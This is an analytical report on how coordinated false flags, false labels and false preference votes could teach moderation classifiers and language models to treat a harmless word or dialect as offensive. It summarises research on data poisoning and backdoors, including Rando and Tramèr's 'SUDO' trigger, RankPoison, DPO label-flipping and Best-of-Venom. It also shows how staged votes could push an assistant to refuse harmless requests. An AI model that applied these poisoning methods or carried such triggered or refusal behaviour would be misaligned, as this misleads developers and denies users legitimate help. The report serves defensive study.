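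Outsiders often can't check such decisions. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms under European Union law. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the platform is unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of the centre's cases about suspended accounts. The centre then decides for the user by default. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved. That figure is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because users appeal decisions they think are wrong, and some reversals may have been defaults.

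Nobody in these accounts traced a false report into a training set or compared a classifier before and after a reporting campaign. Meta's statement that it trains on reviewers' decisions and the loop that Etienne and Çelebi describe show that a false report could enter a training set.

### How accurate ordinary flags are

The main evidence that users flag honestly comes from Yahoo Answers. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 10 million reports from 2012 and 2013. Users could file as many reports as they liked and faced no penalty for false ones. Yet the number of reports a user filed correlated closely with the number that inspectors confirmed, at 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For reports that users received, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.87. The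 researchers concluded that, in general, users were not exploiting the system.

That conclusion is plausible, but a correlation does not measure what share of the reports were correct. If inspectors had confirmed exactly three in ten of every user's reports, the correlation would have been perfect, even though 70% of the reports were wrong. Figures for a whole site can also hide a small campaign against one word. The study is good evidence against widespread abuse of flags on that site, but it provides little evidence about targeted abuse.

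Users can also correctly flag a post that breaks the rules but choose the wrong category. Etienne and Çelebi reviewed 8,975 items by hand. Of the 1,492 they counted from Instagram in France, 950 violated some policy, mostly as spam or scams, but users had reported them all as false news. A platform that used these categories as training labels would have taught its model to confuse spam with misinformation, even without any campaign. Etienne and Çelebi could explain 55% of the inaccuracy by sorting reporters into four profiles. However, they assumed that users who reported a post containing any disputable claim did so because of that claim, so their method was not designed to detect insincerity.

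### What a campaign does to precision

Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 (1%) are violations. Honest users flag 30% of the violations and 0.2% of the harmless posts, which makes 300 correct flags and 198 mistaken ones. Precision is 300 out of 498, or about 60%. These users are 150 times as likely to flag a violation as a harmless post, but harmless posts outnumber violations 99 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many mistaken flags.

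Now a campaign flags another 0.5% of the harmless posts, or 495. Precision falls to 300 out of 993, or about 30%. The effect on the labels depends on what the platform does with the flags:

| | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged violations | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged harmless posts | 198 | 693 |
| Precision of flags | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong "violation" labels if every flag becomes a label | 198 | 693 |
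| Wrong "violation" labels if reviewers make no mistakes | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong "violation" labels if reviewers uphold 5% of mistaken or false flags | about 10 | about 35 |

If the platform uses flags as labels, the wrong labels more than triple and outnumber the correct ones by over two to one. The 700 violations that nobody flagged are also labeled harmless.

If perfect reviewers check every flagged post, the campaign creates no wrong labels, but it doubles their workload. If reviewers catch all 300 flagged violations but mistake 5% of the harmless posts for violations, about 10% of the "violation" labels are wrong, compared with 3% before the campaign. Review therefore prevents most of the wrong labels, as long as reviewers don't become less careful as the queue grows.

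A campaign that targets a single word can distort the data more than these averages suggest. Suppose the word appears in 1,000 of the posts, ten of which are violations, and the campaign aims all 495 of its flags at harmless posts containing it. With about five more flags from honest users, half of the posts containing the word are flagged, and only about three of those flags are correct. If flags are used as labels, the training data will mark about half of the posts containing the word as violations, when the true rate is 1%.

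### Flags also decide what gets a label

Flags affect which posts enter the training data even when reviewers make no mistakes. In the example, reviewers see only 300 of the 1,000 violations. Kayes and colleagues found a similar gap on Yahoo Answers, where about 40% of suspended users had never received a flag. A classifier trained only on flagged posts would learn little about the kinds of abuse users overlook or don't bother to report.

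The result also depends on where the platform gets its examples of harmless posts. In the campaign against one word, if reviewers wrongly uphold 5% of the flags on harmless posts, they label about 28 of the 500 flagged posts with the word (6%) as violations, compared with about 62% of the other flagged posts. If the platform trains only on reviewed posts, the word will look like a sign that a post is harmless, and the campaign will have backfired. For the word to look like a sign of a violation instead, reviewers would have to uphold more than 60% of the campaign's flags.

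But suppose the platform, with the same flags and verdicts, also treats every unflagged post as a harmless example. Then 2.8% of posts with the word are labeled violations, compared with 0.3% of all other posts, so posts with the word look about nine times as likely to be violations.

Penalties for false reports would not stop a group from skewing the sample with accurate reports. If its members flagged only the 10 real violations that contain the word, 10 of the 12 reviewed posts with the word would be violations.

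Platforms can reduce the problem by also labeling a random sample of posts, which would show how people ordinarily use the word. But random sampling is an inefficient way to find abuse, since 1,000 posts would contain only about ten violations.

Published figures give a rough idea of how much moderation starts outside the platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported about 172 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, and 155,213 taken after ordinary notices of illegal content. TikTok reported about 259 million and 95,993. If labels come from all these decisions, notices of illegal content can account for only a tiny share of them.

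These figures don't show how many removals began with a flag alleging only that a post breaks the platform's own rules, because such a flag is not a notice of illegal content. The data are also unreliable. Snapchat listed 2,961 notice-based actions in its own report and 1,755,538 in the European Union's public database, though the two should describe the same activity.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), which gives flags more influence over that content. A dispute about an allegedly offensive word is more likely to fall into this category than to be grouped with terrorism and fraud, which Meta still looks for itself. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that he was worried about the changes to the company's harmful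 content policies, which leave bullying and harassment to user reports. SMEX, a digital rights organization, argues that Meta's published figures probably no longer reflect what is happening on its platforms, because the changes affect how it assesses and reports violations such as hate speech. If Meta's training labels come from the same moderation decisions, they would shift too.

### Notices under the Digital Services Act

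The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some protection against false notices, mainly against people who send many of them. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a platform must decide on notices of illegal content diligently and objectively, and tell the sender its decision. A notice can also expose the platform to liability, because the platform is treated as knowing about illegal content if a diligent provider could recognize the illegality from the notice without a detailed legal examination. Platforms therefore have a reason to remove borderline content, although a complaint about an ordinary word should rarely be enough to establish such knowledge.

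A platform that removes a post must send the user a statement of reasons, which says whether the decision followed a notice. The user has at least six months to complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automation alone. People who send notices have the same right to complain when the platform rejects their notices, so a campaign can request a review of every rejected report.

Article 23 provides for temporary suspensions of people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices or complaints. Platforms must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent in a given period, what share of everything they sent was unfounded, how serious the misuse was and what the person intended. They must also publish how many suspensions they impose.

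These criteria apply to one sender at a time. Five accounts that each send 99 of the 495 false reports in the example would stand out, but if 495 people send one each, nobody has sent them frequently. The duty covers only notices of illegal content and complaints about the platform's decisions, so a platform that wants to penalize false flags under its own rules has to design its own system.

The act's "trusted flaggers" face stricter checks. A national regulator grants this status to organizations that have expertise in a type of illegal content, are independent of the platforms, and report accurately and objectively. Platforms must handle their notices first but are still responsible for checking whether the content is illegal, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). If a platform shows that a trusted flagger has sent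 many inaccurate notices, the regulator can investigate, suspend the flagger's status during the investigation, and eventually revoke it.

There were more than 70 trusted flaggers in 2026, according to Agence Europe. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven for *There is literally zero funding*. One said that applying took six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work. This would discourage a casual campaign from seeking the status. But the interviewees' workload was growing while their resources stayed the same, which could make honest mistakes more likely.

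Trusted flaggers also account for very little moderation so far. Facebook reported 1,116 actions based on their notices in the second half of 2025, and X reported 922. Platforms and other organizations run similar voluntary schemes. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, describes a study that counted 47 of them, some devoted to hate speech, and found that they often chose members by reputation.

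## How a classifier learns that a harmless word is offensive

A false label does harm only when a developer trains a classifier on it. The harm depends largely on how many other examples of the word are in the training data. A hundred false labels barely change how a classifier treats a common word, but they can make a rare word look offensive most of the time.

### How a word gains weight

Simple text classifiers give each word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a post and convert the total into a probability. The total is usually in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds that a post is offensive are the chance that it is divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Adding 1.1 to the log-odds triples the odds, and adding 3.9 multiplies them by about 50.

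In naive Bayes, one of the oldest methods, a word's weight comes straight from the label counts:

weight = ln(offensive examples with the word ÷ harmless examples with the word) − ln(all offensive examples ÷ all harmless examples)

Suppose a training set has 100,000 examples, of which 5% are offensive. One harmless word appears in 1,000 examples and another in 40. Because abusive posts contain ordinary words too, 5% of the examples containing each word are offensive. This matches the overall rate, so both words have a weight of zero. A campaign then adds 100 staged examples of each word, all labeled offensive.

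| | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled offensive before | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Labeled offensive after | 150 of 1,100 (13.6%) | 102 of 140 (73%) |
| Poisoned share of the word's examples | 9% | 71% |
| Odds multiplied by | 3 | 51 |
| Increase in weight | about 1.1 | about 3.9 |
| New score of a post that used to score 10% | 25% | 85% |

In each case the staged examples make up only 0.1% of the training set. They leave the number of harmless examples unchanged, so the odds rise in proportion to the number of offensive examples, which goes from 50 to 150 for the common word and from 2 to 102 for the rare word. With a threshold of 0.7, the platform would remove the post with the rare word and keep the one with the common word. The campaign would need 2,500 staged examples to push the common word to 73% as well.

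A new word is even more vulnerable because it has no harmless history. Developers can guard against drawing conclusions from tiny samples with a technique called smoothing, which adds a few imaginary examples at the average rate of offensiveness. With 20 imaginary examples, one of them offensive, ten staged labels would give a new word a rate of 37% instead of 100%, but a hundred would still give it 84%.

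The attack therefore takes the least effort on rare, new and niche words. It also blocks fewer posts when it targets these words, at least until they become common. But a word that is rare in the training data may be part of everyday speech in a small community, and the classifier would then block many of that community's posts.

This assumes that reviewers accept every staged label. If they wrongly uphold only 5% of the 100 complaints, the rare word's rate stays at 5%, but if they uphold half, it rises to 37%.

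### Identity terms

A real classifier learned to penalize harmless words without any attacker. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a toxicity model built from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labeled toxic or non-toxic. Early versions of the model gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". The researchers worked at Jigsaw, which Operation Google had targeted a year before the paper.

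The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the researchers' test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had a similar rate, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, which is between the rates for the two words in the example after the attack. "Queer" appeared in only about 77 comments, roughly half of them toxic. "Atheist" and "feminist" were about as common in toxic comments as in the rest.

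Dixon and colleagues blame the mix of comments rather than wrong labels. A staged campaign would only have to create a similar imbalance, so this case is good evidence that the last step of the attack works. It doesn't show how easily a campaign could get its examples into the data.

### When context helps

The Jigsaw model was a convolutional neural network, which processes short runs of neighboring words, so it could in principle have learned to tell an insult from a self-description. But Dixon and colleagues explain that with too little data, the model had "no error signal that would require these distinctions". If most training comments with a word are toxic, a model that penalizes the word by itself makes few mistakes during training, so training does little to correct this.

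Newer models such as BERT have a head start because developers train them on large amounts of ordinary text before training them on moderation labels. This should protect them best against campaigns like Operation Google, which put the code word in hateful sentences, because the rest of the sentence already accounts for the label.

False labels on ordinary sentences are harder to counteract. If people mark harmless remarks about shopping or the weather as offensive whenever they contain a certain word, the word is the only thing the staged examples have in common. Context then helps only if the data also include plenty of similar sentences that contain the word and are labeled harmless. The common word still has 950 such sentences, but the rare word has 38, against 102 labeled offensive, and a model that fits those labels well will learn to flag the rare word.

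Tests of real classifiers show that a model that reads context can still rely on keywords. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HATECHECK*, wrote 3,728 short test cases and ran them through two BERT models and two commercial classifiers. On neutral statements that mention a protected group, the BERT models were right 21% and 59% of the time. Perspective, one of the commercial classifiers, was right on 84% of these statements but on only 16% of the sentences that quoted hate speech in order to condemn it. On reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, no classifier reached 40%.

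The other commercial system, SiftNinja, passed every neutral statement about a protected group, but it also missed 92% of the plainest expressions of hatred. It caught half of the hateful sentences that used slurs, so it seems to have passed nearly everything unless it detected particular words. A low rate of over-blocking can therefore come from a classifier that is poor at detecting hatred.

### An experiment with dialect

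The poisoned feature can be a whole dialect instead of a single word. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) trained small language models on harmless prompts and answers mixed with a few poisoned pairs. In each poisoned pair, a prompt in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) received a toxic answer based on one of ten stereotypes about Black people. They then gave the models equivalent prompts in AAVE and Standard American English, and measured the toxicity of the answers with Detoxify, an automatic classifier.

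The table shows the toxicity scores for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B, AAVE | 1B, Standard | 3B, AAVE | 3B, Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 3,800 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 7.99 | 1.79 | 3.42 | 1.21 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 23.84 | 11.5 | 35.07 | 4.47 |
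| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 16.58 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.40 | 2.43 | 1.82 |

With 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones, both models became much more toxic toward AAVE prompts. The other results were erratic. The larger model was less toxic with 4 or 40 poisoned examples than with none. When the researchers mixed 200 poisoned examples with 15,000 clean ones, the smaller model's score rose to 66.1, while the larger model's stayed below its score before poisoning. Only some rows of the results support Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more susceptible. The smaller model's score for Standard English also rose, from 0.30 to 11.5.

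Detoxify also missed some of the damage, because an answer can contain a stereotype in polite language. At the 5% poisoning rate, GPT-4o flagged stereotypes in 72% of the larger model's answers to AAVE prompts.

The experiment poisoned models that generate answers rather than classifiers, and the researchers wrote whole training examples, which someone with only a report button can't do. It does show that an ordinary way of speaking can trigger learned behavior after as few as 200 bad examples. A developer who checked label counts word by word could miss such a pattern because it is spread over many words.

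### Word lists

A word can also come to be treated as offensive because it appears on a list. Researchers have used word lists from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate terms to which volunteers contributed. For example, Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017) used lists scraped from Hatebase in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*.

The effect of a false entry depends on how people use the list. If they use it only to find posts for honest raters to label, the entry may backfire, as false reports can. If a developer instead treats every post with a listed word as hateful, a single entry would make all 1,000 examples of the common word count as offensive, doing far more damage than 100 staged labels.

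Lists can also distort tests. HateCheck generates most of its cases by inserting group names and slurs into templates such as "You are just a [SLUR] to me." If a harmless word got into the list of slurs, a classifier that correctly treated it as harmless would score lower. Röttger and colleagues had five annotators check every case and dropped any where fewer than four agreed with the intended label. This would probably catch many false entries, although the template above sounds insulting with almost any noun.

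The vocabulary of Operation Google appeared in published research within about a year. Taylor and colleagues give "skypes" and "googles" as examples of hate speech code words. They collected text from extremist websites and linked Twitter accounts, then compared how words were used there and in cleaner text. In the cleaner text, the words used most like "skypes" included WhatsApp and Snapchat, while in the hateful text they included "cockroaches" and "animals".

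The listing is correct in those communities but wrong nearly everywhere else. Taylor and colleagues argue that detecting hate speech requires context and cannot depend on a fixed list. But they released their data and method so that others could expand existing lexicons, and anyone who copied only the words would lose the context that justified listing them.

A widely shared classifier can spread mistakes in much the same way. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Perspective became the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. If Perspective misjudged a word, researchers who used it to evaluate other models could reproduce the error without seeing the original labels. Its closure at the end of 2026 removes this shared source of error, though its successors could create a new one.

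### Models that read a written policy

Platforms increasingly use language models that apply written rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the moderation policy from thousands of labeled examples, without being given the policy itself. The company's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead take the policy and a post together and return a verdict with their reasoning. *CoPE* (2025) presents a smaller and cheaper model for the same job.

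This removes the dependence on labels for each word. If nobody trains the model on the platform's flags or verdicts, 100 staged labels about a rare word have no effect on it. A developer can also correct a bad rule by editing a sentence, without collecting new examples. But the output may still be a probability. The system in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the chance that a post violates the policy and applies a threshold. Anything that makes a word look slightly worse can therefore still push a borderline post over the threshold.

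The best evidence on how well such models work on real posts comes from Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. They labeled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and compared several models with Bluesky's own moderation. In 1,000 random posts, of which 27 were unsafe, Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the unsafe ones and Bluesky's system found 12%. Gemini was better overall, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were unsafe, which works out at about 15 false alarms, whereas Bluesky's system made none. These percentages are uncertain because the sample had only 27 unsafe posts.

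The older methods are still in use. Meta (2026) said in March that it would deploy its more advanced systems over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its current methods. Bloomberg reports that the new systems are built on large language models. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, and that the company expected that share to grow by the end of the year. That figure doesn't show how much of the work language models did.

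Reddit is further behind. Its Rules Hub uses a language model to assess whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule, while the older Automod looks for words and patterns. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that moderators from more than 700 communities helped test Rules Hub, but that in August 2026 it was available only to newly created communities. Reddit said the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Majumdar and colleagues found that on Bluesky an automated service handled labels such as nudity and self-harm, while human moderators assigned "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", the labels most relevant to staged offense.

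OpenAI combines the two approaches. In areas such as self-harm, small classifiers first pick out relevant content, and a slower model then checks it against the policy. If a small classifier wrongly selects posts because of one word, the second model can clear them, and the mistake only uses extra computing time. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, so developers have a reason to keep collecting labels.

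### What a campaign could still influence

A moderation policy becomes a more valuable target once a model applies it automatically. If a platform responds to a staged controversy by banning a harmless word, the model may enforce the ban on every post. Precise rules give some protection. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the names and short descriptions of violations, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate.

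An exception helps only if the model uses it. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, were asked to quote the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated. Each left about half of the policy's 177 rules uncited, though some of those rules may not have been relevant. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. The verdict on a supposedly offensive word could therefore depend on which passage a model relies on.

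*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that retrieves similar past cases and classifies a new post by a vote among their labels. Rare words are vulnerable here too, because if most of the stored cases containing a word are staged, they may decide the vote. But an operator who finds the bad cases can edit the library without retraining anything.

Human judgments also shape how developers train and test these models. OpenAI rewarded an internal predecessor of gpt-oss-safeguard for matching the verdicts of human experts, and it tests the public models against a "golden set" of trusted labels. If a staged judgment got into that set, the model's correct answers would count as errors, and a developer might revise the policy until the model made the mistake the attacker wanted. The test is hard because a model must classify each text correctly under several policies at once. Maginative's *OpenAI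 Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger public model scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for GPT-5. With that many errors, developers could easily overlook a few wrong labels about one word.

Finally, a language model has background knowledge that did not come from moderators. If its training text included years of argument about a symbol such as the "OK" sign, it may treat an innocent use as suspicious. It may instead be more lenient than a poorly informed rater if that text explained that the story began as a hoax. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists sarcasm, humor and coded language among the things these models struggle with, and arguments over a staged symbol usually contain all three.

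*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the company's new systems often miss nuance and remove posts they shouldn't, especially in languages other than English. It also reports Meta's statement that its latest tests showed 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers make. Because that figure is an average, the systems could still do worse than reviewers on a particular disputed word.

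### Adding ordinary uses of the word

For classifiers trained on labels, the obvious fix is to add harmless examples of the word. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the most affected identity terms, enough to bring the proportion of toxic examples among those containing each term in line with the whole dataset. They assumed that published articles were harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. They also matched the passages to comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model had learned to associate short length with toxicity.

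The researchers measured bias by adding up how far the false-alarm rate for each identity term differed from the overall rate. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94, a drop of 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the extra data alone did not explain the improvement. The fix was easy to make and barely changed overall accuracy on ordinary comments, but most of the bias remained.

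In the earlier example, a full repair would take more work than the attack. Each staged label needs 19 harmless examples to bring the rate back to 5%, so cancelling 100 of them takes 1,900 examples for either the common word or the rare one. A partial repair is much easier, since 55 ordinary examples of the rare word would bring the post that scored 85% just below the 70% threshold.

Finding those examples may be difficult. Developers first have to know which word is affected, and Dixon and colleagues chose their 51 identity terms by hand. A new or niche word may not appear in Wikipedia at all. Examples can also become scarcer once the classifier is in use, because people avoid words that get their posts removed. Warner and colleagues encountered concern about this kind of conformity in their workshops, and they warn that manipulating the model could make it worse.

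They suggest training a separate model for each community as one way to contain bad feedback. A campaign in one community would then not affect the other communities' filters, and a word could keep its local meaning. But each community would have fewer examples of every word, so by the same arithmetic its model would be easier to shift.

Counterexamples no longer fix the classifier when the meaning of the word has really changed. Suppose 30% of current posts containing the word are hateful. If a developer adds old or neutral text until only 5% of the training examples containing it are hateful, the classifier will understate the odds of hatred by a factor of about eight. A fresh sample of current posts, labeled by raters who can see the surrounding conversation, would show both uses in realistic proportions. For a system that reads a policy, the equivalent is a rule that describes the hateful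 use and explicitly allows the ordinary one.

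## What false preference comparisons do to a language model

Most human judgments used to train an assistant compare two answers. A group that wants an assistant to avoid a harmless word can therefore pretend to prefer refusals, or answers that leave the word out. Experiments since 2023 have shown that small numbers of false comparisons can change how a language model behaves. None of the experiments described here tested staged offense at a harmless word, so any estimate of its effect is inferred from tests with other targets.

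### From votes to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score, or reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring A. The chance is 80% if A's reward is 1.39 higher and 20% if it is 1.39 lower. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. When raters have compared the same two kinds of answer many times, the best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses.

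The assistant then trains to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its starting behavior. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give a formula for the ideal result. For a choice between refusing and answering normally, it comes to:

odds of refusing after training = odds before × e^((reward of refusal − reward of normal answer) ÷ β)

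β is the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same ideal result. Kusaka and colleagues set β to 0.1 in their DPO experiments, which greatly magnifies small differences in reward.

### Sixty votes against a word

Suppose 100 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons involve a certain word. Each compares a normal answer with a refusal, and honest raters prefer the normal answer in 80 of them. The normal answer's reward is then higher by ln(80 ÷ 20), or 1.39. If a campaign adds 60 votes for refusal, the count becomes 80 to 80 and the difference falls to zero. Those 60 votes make up about 0.06% of the dataset but 37.5% of the comparisons involving the word. If the campaigners instead replaced honest raters who preferred the normal answer, 30 votes would be enough, because each would move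 one vote from the normal answer to refusal.

Erasing the preference doesn't by itself make an assistant refuse. The table applies the formula to an assistant that refused 1% of requests containing the word before this training:

| Staged votes | Normal answer vs. refusal | Share of all comparisons | Refusal rate if β = 1 | Refusal rate if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 to 20 | 0% | 0.25% | almost 0% |
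| 60 | 80 to 80 | 0.06% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 80 to 120 | 0.10% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 160 | 80 to 180 | 0.16% | 2.2% | 97% |

With 60 staged votes, the comparisons no longer discourage refusal, and the assistant behaves as it did before. With 160, it refuses nearly every time if β is 0.1, but only slightly more often than before if β is 1. The table shows how sensitive the outcome is, but it is not a forecast, because real training can stop well short of the ideal result.

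The example assumes that the campaigners can reach the right comparisons. If the word appears in one comparison in a thousand and the developer hands out comparisons at random, the group would have to judge about 60,000 to see the word 60 times. Campaigners who can write their own prompts would find this much easier. The group also needs pairs that contain a refusal, because if both answers are normal, its members can only vote against the one that uses the word more. The example also assumes that every vote counts equally and that no aggregation rule discourages lying.

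The biggest simplification is that the word has its own score. A real reward model scores whole texts, and each comparison affects the scores of similar texts. This may protect the word, because the other 99,900 comparisons may train the reward model to score helpful answers to harmless requests above refusals, and this preference may extend to requests containing the word. The campaign would then need more than 60 votes. But the effect of the staged votes may also spread, making the assistant more likely to refuse requests that contain the word's plural, its synonyms or other words that often appear near it.

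### When raters can only choose

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested what dishonest annotators could achieve by changing only which answer is marked as better. They used a public dataset of comparisons about harmlessness. They tried to make LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, give longer answers, which would raise costs for anyone who pays by length.

Their method, RankPoison, reversed 5% of the comparisons, using pairs in which the losing answer was much longer but not much worse. The poisoned model gave longer answers than a clean one to 73% of test prompts. When the researchers picked pairs with a longer losing answer at random, the figure was 57%. Random reversals also raised the share of harmful answers more, from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison.

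In a variant of the experiment that comes closer to an attack on a symbol, Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of the comparisons to favor answers with more exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Reversing comparisons in the other direction might teach a model to avoid a mark or a word, but the researchers did not test this. RankPoison also assumes access to the whole dataset, while a real annotator may see only a small part of it.

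Kusaka and colleagues worked out how few reversals could produce a given effect. In their analysis, a reward is a weighted sum of an answer's numerical features. The matrix Φ holds the differences in features between the two answers in each comparison, and the vector ζ holds the attacker's changes to the labels. If the features stay fixed during training, any two attacks with the same product Φζ produce the same reward model. When a dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features, many attacks have the same product, and the attacker can look for the one that reverses the fewest labels.

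They used this method to reduce the 5% of comparisons that RankPoison reverses. It cut the number of reversals by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. The largest cut also weakened the attack, making answers 27% longer instead of 55%. On a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, the method did not reduce the number of reversals, because the models had more features than there were comparisons to train on. A larger dataset can therefore let an attacker cut more of the reversals, although each false vote makes up a smaller share of the data.

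*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes a simplified form of DPO that trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Training moves a model in small steps, and the gradient determines the direction of each step. In this setting, reversing one comparison shifts the gradient by the same amount whatever state the model is in. The attacker needs a set of reversals whose shifts add up to the total the attack requires. If no set within the attacker's limit reaches that total, the attack is impossible, and the paper derives conditions that guarantee no such set exists.

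The researchers' bounds depend on how similar the shifts are. Sixty reversals can move the gradient 60 times as far as one if they all push in the same direction, but only about eight times as far if their directions are unrelated, because the combined effect then grows with the square root of their number. Votes against a single word would probably push in similar directions, so the mathematics suggests, by inference, that a focused campaign is more efficient than scattered false votes. The researchers' tests on real data were small, with 7 planted reversals among 50 comparisons and 10 among 401, and they designed the tests so that a successful attack existed.

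### When attackers change the prompts or write the answers

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr gave the attacker more control. They added a secret trigger such as "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and reversed the comparisons for those prompts, which marked the harmful answers as preferred. They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains the assistant using scores from a separate reward model. The trained model gave harmful answers when the trigger appeared.

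In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report that the PPO attack needed about 4% of the data. They achieved a similar effect on DPO by reversing 0.5% of the comparisons, or about 212 of 42,537, in tests on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used a cleanly trained copy of each model to choose the most damaging comparisons to reverse. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.3 when they reversed the same number at random. The most damaging comparisons differed between models, and those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with the others, so a campaign without access to the model would find it hard to choose them.

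Without a trigger, even the chosen reversals had to make up about 25% of the data, which Pathmanathan and colleagues call impractical, and random reversals had to make up about 50%. These shares are high because a general change has to overcome all the honest comparisons, whereas a trigger lets the model learn an exception. Staged offense at a word is more like the triggered attack, because the campaigners want the assistant to behave differently only when the word comes up.

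An attacker who can write answers can create a pair instead of waiting for a suitable one. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a language model write answers that praised or criticized one of six targets, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They added comparisons containing these answers to two public datasets. The added comparisons made up 1% of the first dataset and 4.6% of the second. The first dataset comes from votes on Reddit, so in principle anyone with an account could have influenced it. The researchers also put some of the answers into the examples that the assistant learned to imitate before it trained on rewards.

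The assistant, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5, then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one for further training. After three rounds, the attack had worked for 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, the assistant's best answer praised the target on at least 95% of test prompts. Criticism was harder to teach. In five attempts, at most 3% of the best answers contained the desired criticism.

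A reward model can only reward what the assistant already writes. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the clean assistant already produced the desired text in more than 5.3% of its answers. That threshold is specific to their setup, but the same logic applies to refusals. If an assistant almost never refuses requests containing a word, its reward model will have few refusals to reward.

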